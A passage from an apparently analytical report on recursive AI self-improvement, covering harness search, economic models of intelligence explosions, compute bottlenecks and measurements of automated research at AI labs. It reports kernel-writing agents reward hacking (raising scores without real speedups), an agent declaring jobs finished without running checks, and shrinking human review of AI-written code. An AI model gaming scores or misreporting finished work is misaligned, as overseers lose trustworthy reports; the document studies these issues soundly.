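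The evidence is firmer that an improver benefits from a record of its own work. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested an improver that continued from an existing harness, with or without a memory of past harness edits. The memory recorded the reason for each edit, its predicted effect and its actual effect. Over ten coding runs, it raised final scores by an average of 2.36 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). This shows accumulation in the improver, which EverMine did not find for an agent's written lessons. It isn't self-improvement, though, because people designed the memory.

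Together, the tests support the claim that agents can make a better improver, at least once and in some settings. None of them has shown that the gains hold up over a series of improvers, each produced by the one before.

### Is the model a ceiling?

None of these harness gains change the model's weights, and many researchers think this limits how large the gains can be. They argue that all the system's knowledge is in the weights. In their view, a harness selects what the model sees and which of its outputs to keep, so it can draw out abilities the model already has but can't create new ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by its model in this way.

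STOP, an earlier system, gives an improver its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026) reports that the improver's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Self-improvement can evidently make a system worse if it starts below some level of ability.

The weak point of the ceiling argument is the idea that a model "contains" a result. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in one sense it contains almost any program. The practical question is how many attempts it needs to produce a particular one.

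Suppose the best solution to a problem needs ten improvements in a row, and the model finds each with a probability of 5 per cent per attempt. The chance of getting all ten in a single attempt is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in ten trillion. Now add an external scorer, a program that runs each attempt and measures the result. The system keeps every improvement and builds on it. Each step takes 20 attempts on average, so the whole solution takes

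$$10 \times \frac{1}{0.05} = 200$$

The model could never have produced this solution in one attempt, and its weights haven't changed. It lacked information about which attempts had worked, and the scorer supplied it.

This doesn't remove the ceiling altogether. If one of the ten steps needs an idea that the model produces only once in a million attempts, that step alone takes a million attempts on average. The calculation also assumes that each step raises the score by itself, which is often untrue in real searches. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two agents scored lower than their parents but led to one that beat all its predecessors. A search that kept only the current best agent would have discarded those two.

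One of AIDE²'s outside benchmarks, for example, was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the search had not included. Both evolved versions found the same family of changes in all three of their runs. The starting agent and the engineers' agent each found something comparable in at most one run. A better search therefore made a rare result reliable. Someone who had tested only the older agents could easily have attributed their failures to the model.

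But an agent can search more without a better harness. *Dalek* cites an experiment by Wang and others (2026) in which automatic harness improvement did not consistently beat using the same budget for more attempts. The improved harnesses also had limited success on new tasks. A fair test of any self-improving system should include more attempts on the same budget as a baseline, and many published comparisons omit it.

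Search also depends on having a scorer. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of them were in fields where the check was a test with a definite answer, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audited 21 automated research systems and found that 17, including ADAS and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chose what to keep by a single score. Where no good scorer exists, the model has to judge its own attempts, so the ceiling argument still mostly holds.

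### How harness gains can reach the model

There are two ways for an agent's work to change the model itself.

One way for a model to improve itself is to improve the programs used to train it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known system that does this. It keeps a database of programs and their scores. A model writes new versions, and a fixed evaluator tests them. Srikanth and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the systems that write *kernels*, the low-level routines that do a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make the next model cheaper to train.

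How much cheaper depends on how much of the training run the kernel accounts for. If it takes up a share $s$ of the time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the new training time is

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

Suppose a kernel takes 10 per cent of training time and an agent makes it 1.25 times as fast. Training then takes 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98 of the original time, a saving of 2 per cent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10 per cent. To save more, the agent has to speed up other parts of the run, and it can't save more on each part than that part's share of the training time.

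Measured speedups can also disappear in use. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents write kernels, timed each one by itself, and then put it into real training programs. They counted a case as *reward hacking* if the agent raised the score without a matching real benefit. This happened in 55 per cent of 38 cases with the starting agent and 32 per cent with the final one. The fall is encouraging because the search never selected for less reward hacking. However, a laboratory that added up the isolated speedups would still overestimate its savings.

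Agents can also work on the training method. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), one agent designs optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's weights during training). A second agent improves the first agent's instructions, but its own instructions stay fixed. According to the paper, another experiment with matched budgets is needed to show that building on earlier versions beats starting afresh each time.

The other way is to train the model on its own successful runs. MetaRSI shows how this can work alongside changes to the harness. In one example, an agent keeps declaring a job finished without running the check that would have exposed a mistake. Judging from the logs, the model appears to be able to recognize that a check is necessary, but it doesn't run one by default. The system first adds reminders to the harness, which take effect at once. It then collects new runs, turns the good ones into training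 examples and retrains the model. If the model now runs the check unprompted, the system deletes the reminders.

This deliberately absorbs advice into the model, which also frees space in the context window. After changing the harness, MetaRSI has to collect new runs before it trains, because the earlier runs came from a system that no longer exists. *WHALE* (2026) also optimises the harness and the weights together, using Meta-Harness for the harness.

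Training on successful runs has a similar ceiling. Tan and colleagues point out that such data can't teach an ability the runs never show. For example, an agent that never solves a certain kind of problem produces no examples of how to solve it.

Search can supply some of those missing examples. In the ten-step problem, the model had almost no chance of finding the solution in one attempt, but a search with a scorer found it in about 200. That solution can be added to the training data. If training raises the model's chance of finding each step in similar problems from 5 to 10 per cent, the next search takes 100 attempts, and the original number of attempts is enough for harder problems. This is the most plausible way for harness work to get past a fixed model's limits, but it requires a trustworthy scorer and a training run in every round.

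## When do research gains feed on themselves?

Research gains compound only if each one speeds up later research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists worked out the mathematics of this balance decades ago, and several groups have recently adapted it to AI.

### The Jones equation

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It relates the amount of research labour, $L$, to the level of technology, $A$. For AI, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take $A$ to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when it takes half as much compute to train a model to a given level of ability. The equation gives the rate at which technology improves, $\dot{A}$:

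$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher, and $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if $\lambda$ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.5. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why doubling the researchers may not double progress. A second identical factory doubles output, but when two teams do the same research, the second discovery is mostly worthless.

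The last symbol, $\beta$, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by $A$:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent every time technology doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research effort.

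### When AI does the research

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how AI changes this equation. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can. The amount of research labour is then the compute devoted to research, $C$, multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so $L = CA$. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

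$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With compute held fixed, the growth rate rises as technology improves if the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$ is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. The exponent is above 1 when $\lambda > \beta$, which means that the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

Imagine two laboratories whose technology takes a year to double the first time:

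| | Speeds up | Slows down |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Exponent, $1 + \lambda - \beta$ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Both laboratories have fully automated their research, and both get more AI labour with every doubling. The second still slows down, because its problems get harder faster than its workforce grows. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves this possibility out.

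Historical data give some support to the first case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a study whose central estimates of the returns to research ($\lambda/\beta$ here) range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Any value above 1 means acceleration once AI supplies the labour. But the paper warns that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

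Ord points out that his equation describes an explosion of efficiency, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats the equation as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The equation also leaves out the period in which AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this period by dividing research into tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share that only people can do. A harness could raise efficiency by wasting fewer tokens, or capability by letting an agent run a kind of experiment that only people could run before.

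### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues break feedback into links so that it can be measured in practice. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The strength of a loop is the product of its links' elasticities. If several loops lead back to the same place, their strengths add up. Progress accelerates by itself when the total exceeds 1.

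Ord's exponent is an example. When $A$ rises by 1 per cent, the rate of progress changes directly by $1-\beta$ per cent. The rise in $A$ also provides 1 per cent more AI labour, which raises the rate of progress by $\lambda$ per cent. The total is $(1-\beta) + (1 \times \lambda)$, which is Ord's exponent.

For today's AI, where people still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three links:

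$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from capability} \times \text{capability gain from efficiency} > 1$$

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. A given percentage rise in research effort has therefore gone with about the same percentage rise in efficiency, so the first link is about 1.
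2. The second link is how much more productive research becomes with each extra ECI point. This is the unknown.
3. The third link is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

The product exceeds 1 if the second link is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

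Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

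Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if the true figure were twofold, the result would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research output also rises by less than the engineers' productivity, because research needs more than labour.

However, 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point seems to be growing. If the first eight points had added 5 per cent each, the last eight would have needed to add 13 per cent each to reach the same total. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration by itself now but could become strong enough in the near future.

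### How solid is the 15 per cent threshold?

In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say it is meant as a first draft. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that the paper cites differ widely. The table shows the threshold each one would imply if everything else in the calculation stayed the same:

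| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop would be strong enough at 9 per cent per point. But the threshold could also be higher than calculated, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, each unit of effort would achieve less, and the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent.

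The companies hold much of the missing information, and they don't publish how much of their research budget goes on running AI agents. Public headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. The second link is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from each increase in capability. To learn how far labour can replace compute, they suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

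The third link also depends on an assumption, that better algorithms raise capability just as extra training compute does. In fact, the gains from better algorithms seem to have been larger in larger training runs. An extreme version of this, which the paper gives as an illustration, is

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference until the laboratory gets more compute. A software loop would then stop even if AI researchers kept making discoveries.

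A good reply to this worry is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

### Can AI labour replace compute?

AI research needs experiments, which require compute. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them might be left waiting for compute. But they might learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models first.

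Economists describe this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a laboratory can keep increasing its research effort by adding labour alone. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps the laboratory's research effort, however much labour it adds.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could examine how strongly the companies shifted from labour to compute.

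The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on how compute is measured. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured as a raw amount, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. It falls to −0.10 when compute is measured by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because each unit of compute got cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale got more expensive.

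Under the first result, AI research can accelerate on fixed compute as long as $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Under the second, it can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues cite figures for the same company and year in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate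 the price of compute in another way.

Even if compute does set a ceiling, it could be far above today's pace. Suppose labour and compute are equally important, and measure both relative to today's levels. A standard formula for research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative and AI labour becomes unlimited, the second term shrinks to zero. With compute still at today's level, research effort then approaches $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$.

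Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers $\rho = -0.2$, an elasticity of about 0.83, and finds a ceiling of roughly 30 times the current pace, close to the $2^5 = 32$ given by the formula above. The ceiling would be 512 times with an elasticity of 0.9, and only twice with 0.5. Even if we know the elasticity is below 1, a small difference in its value separates a slight speedup from an enormous one, and we can't estimate it that precisely from current data.

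Companies can also buy more compute. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips to train still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in a larger version of their model and show that these loops can push the total past the threshold when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They leave the economic loops out of their 15 per cent calculation because they expect them to be slower.

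### Growth spurts

A loop can also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system that depends on two processes, where AI can improve only one. The costs of the two processes add up, so the overall efficiency is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose that both processes start with an efficiency of 1. The overall efficiency is then 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, then

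$$\frac{1}{A} = 1 + \frac{1}{10} = 1.1, \qquad A \approx 0.91$$

The tenfold gain has made the whole system about 1.8 times as efficient. If the second process needed no resources, $A$ would rise to 1, so no improvement in that process could more than double the system's efficiency.

The feedback weakens well before this limit. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement raises efficiency by only 0.09 per cent. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so any loop that runs through this link is now less than a fifth as strong. Progress speeds up and then stalls, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

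A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Their examples are running models more efficiently and drawing out abilities that models already have, which they contrast with designing new architectures. Harness work is also easy to check. The paper doesn't apply its growth-spurt equation to harnesses, so what follows is an inference.

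Suppose half the cost of a research result is the agent's own work, such as reading, coding and fixing errors, and the other half is training runs that the harness can't make cheaper. Even a perfect harness could only double the number of results per dollar. If the agent's work were 80 per cent of the cost, the limit would be five times as many results per dollar. Li and colleagues' system at Meta faces this kind of limit because its playbook didn't shorten the training runs.

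The limit holds only while the other process stays the same. If agents with better harnesses also find cheaper ways to train models, $A_1$ rises too and the spurt can continue. The known gains of this kind are small so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu note.

A harness that makes agents cheaper to run could also start a second loop, in which the savings pay for more agents, which find more savings. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop could push the system past the threshold. However, they cite a METR experiment that suggests the loop is weak at present, because extra agents add little once the existing ones have found all the improvements they can. In the experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their early improvements were cheap, but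 progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The Jones equation assumes that feedback is immediate, with every tiny improvement helping at once to produce the next. In the laboratory with an exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, at which point technology would become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation must stop being accurate before then.

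It leaves out what Ord calls the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If an AI system can improve itself only once a month, it will do so 12 times in a year. Each improvement adds a finite amount, so the total gain over the year is also finite.

This remains true however large the improvements are. A system that starts at 2 and squares its ability every month goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After 12 months its ability is a number with 1,234 digits, which is still finite.

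To reach infinity by a certain date, the system has to complete infinitely many turns before then, so each turn must be shorter than the last, and the times must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers improving the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

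Real generation times can't shrink to zero, because training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. Ord thinks growth will likely go through three phases. It speeds up as AI replaces slow human steps, then settles at a high but steady percentage rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits. Growth in the middle phase could still be extremely fast.

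Ord estimates that one round of the loop takes decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for a better harness. Although the harness loop is the fastest, Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, because the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

Some simple arithmetic shows why speed isn't enough. Suppose a harness improves by 1 per cent every day. If this continues for a year, the result is

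$$1.01^{365} \approx 38$$

or 38 times the original performance. Now suppose that the daily gain halves every 30 days, so that it is 1 per cent at first, 0.5 per cent after a month and 0.25 per cent after two. The total improvement is then only about 1.55 times, even if the work goes on forever.

Compare this with a laboratory that trains three new models in a year, each 50 per cent better than the last:

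$$1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

The slow loop ends far ahead, although it runs only three times while the harness loop runs 365 times. The important factor in a harness loop is how quickly its gains shrink. The research agents in earlier sections behaved much more like the second harness than the first, making most of their progress early in a run.

A laboratory can use both loops. Suppose each of the three new models allows a new round of harness improvements, which multiply the gains by about 1.5 over the next four months. If all the harness improvements carry over from one model to the next, the year's total gain is almost 12-fold. If each new model makes the old harness improvements useless, the total is about 5-fold. Some of the gains would probably be lost, because harnesses don't always transfer to newer models.

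### How to tell compounding from fast progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes feedback with a single number, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In the same way, research gains compound if each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The number is

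$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. $\chi$ is the share of that benefit left after testing, integration, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Suppose that a gain in ability could make later research 30 per cent more productive, but half of the benefit gets lost along the way. Meanwhile, the remaining problems have become hard enough to reduce productivity by 20 per cent. Then

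$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.20} = 0.75$$

and the effect of the gain fades from one cycle to the next. If 80 per cent of the benefit survived, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

Burtsev doesn't discuss harnesses separately, but this model suggests that they could also matter by checking work better, which could raise $\chi$ without any improvement in the AI model. In AIDE²'s kernel tests, the share of cases without reward hacking rose from 45 to 68 per cent. If all else in the loop stayed the same, an increase of that size in $\chi$ would make $\mathcal{R}$ about 1.5 times as large. That is a lot to infer from one kind of task, but it shows how a loop could pass the threshold by wasting less work.

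Burtsev's main point is that rapid progress and compounding are different. If a laboratory doubles its staff and compute, it makes discoveries faster, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. In his basic model, these effects cancel out and $\mathcal{R}$ stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1, and it can be slow with $\mathcal{R}$ above 1, especially if each cycle is long. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most 44 per cent in a year. With a one-month cycle, it could grow almost ninefold.

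His simulations show how misleading the speed of progress can be. He assumes that there is a limit to what current methods can achieve, and records how long AI takes to get 50 per cent and 80 per cent of the way there:

| Feedback | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Weak: $\mathcal{R}$ always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate: $\mathcal{R}$ slightly above 1 for a while | 12.9 | 24.7 |
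| Strongest | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the first number to match surveys of experts and the strengths of feedback to illustrate different possibilities, so these aren't forecasts. In the second row, AI reaches the later milestone 22 years sooner even though its gains never compound. In the third, $\mathcal{R}$ falls back below 1 before AI is halfway to the limit, but the temporary boost still saves about 71 years.

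Gains can also compound across a group of laboratories when they wouldn't in any one of them. For example, two laboratories might each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 on their own. If each also benefits from the other's discoveries with a strength of 0.4, the combined $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1, and the gains grow as they pass back and forth. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that shared tools could make research compound. It also means measurements inside a single company could miss the effect.

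Burtsev would test whether gains are compounding by measuring the parts of $\mathcal{R}$ over several development cycles: how much each increase in AI's ability raises later research productivity, how much of the benefit survives, and how quickly the work gets harder. The ignition test on AIDE² was a small attempt to measure the first of these, and its result was inconclusive.

Ord shows that even good measurements over a limited period cannot prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves later. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10, 20 and 30 per cent in three successive months. If that pattern continued forever, ability would still be finite on every date, although the first three months could look like the start of an explosion towards infinity. An elasticity above 1 is evidence of acceleration now. To judge how long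 it could last, Ord recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how much shorter the generation time can get.

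## What do measurements of real research work show?

Benchmarks test agents on tasks chosen in advance, often because they are easy to score. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the scores may not reflect how much real research AI does, or how that changes the pace of progress. They propose taking measurements at the laboratories themselves, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

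Some measurements of real research work now exist. The easiest ones count activity, such as lines of code. Finished work is harder to count because someone has to judge its quality. The rate at which a laboratory's models improve comes closest to measuring whether research is accelerating, but outsiders can rarely see the data.

### More code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. By the company's own count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and ignores the quality.

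Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, while Anthropic went from having no model to having several good ones. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting code for people to copy and paste. This change to the harness gave the model tools and a loop, so the chart looks like evidence for enabling, but Anthropic released a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same month as Claude Code, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

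Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It covers 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing a broken training run, and rates each on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without any human involvement, and none of the work has reached that level.

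Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026. Globaia, a site that tracks AI progress, gives the later monthly figures:

| | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

Claude makes these ratings itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. When Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, the two agreed exactly 59 per cent of the time and to within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so Claude is at least a consistent rater. However, a difference of one level matters a great deal here, because more than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above and nearly two thirds is just one level below "leads". If Claude slightly overrates itself on those tasks, the 26 per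 cent could be much too high.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude takes over a job and finishes it in the time a person would have needed, the index goes up but research gets no faster.

### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on activity from outside the laboratories comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

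Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. How much of this AI caused depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 times |
| The same, with controls for everything that changed in a given month | 1.46 times |
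| Average effect, using only developers who had not yet adopted AI as controls | 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the method |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest figures average over all the months since adoption, including early ones when the gains were small, and neither is statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to calendar time rather than to AI. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

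The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The gain from AI also grew with time. Developers produced about 1.5 times as much after three months of using it and twice as much after nine. They may have accumulated skill at working with agents, but three new models also came out during the study, and the company's logs don't record which model anyone used. When He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release, a made-up release in August 2025 had as large an estimated effect as the real ones, so the data can't separate the effect of experience from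 that of better models. The harness changed too, because one of the models arrived with a new version of Claude Code.

Most of the strain fell on code reviewers. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent and the share with a written review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

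*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But this group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the gap predates them. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of change, including those with no trace of AI.

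### Asking people how much faster they are

The largest estimates come from surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated around 12 times as much in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

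A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such estimates. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased their time by 19 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

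The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19 per cent slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. The gap between what people felt and what happened is harder to dismiss. METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. It reported in February 2026 that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who expect to gain most probably stay away, which would make the measured speedup too small. Timing is also unreliable when someone runs several agents at once. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data on the size of the increase very weak.

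METR (2026) raised related objections in its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR criticised an internal survey on model use for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate research output from the amount of code instead of from surveys. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, an eightfold rise in code implies that researchers at Anthropic produce more than twice as much research, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

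If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning or reading results, that work limits how much code a researcher can produce, however fast the coding gets. Faster kernels speed up a training run only to a similar limit, set by the parts that get no faster. Code output could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken an eighth of the researcher's time or less, which seems too little for research.

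So the assumption that the amount of other work is fixed must be wrong. The extra code may need less thought because it is less valuable, or AI may be doing some of the thinking too. Kwa's result holds only if the first explanation is false. In a reply to Kwa, one reader writes that their team can now test more product ideas for less money but finds good ones about as often as before. For a team like that, eight times the code could mean only slightly better products. Anthropic itself mentions work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing long-neglected errors. The engineer in charge of one batch of over 800 fixes in April 2026 said it would have taken a person four years. The fixes are real work, but nobody would have spent four years on them without AI, so AI didn't save four years.

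### Finished work

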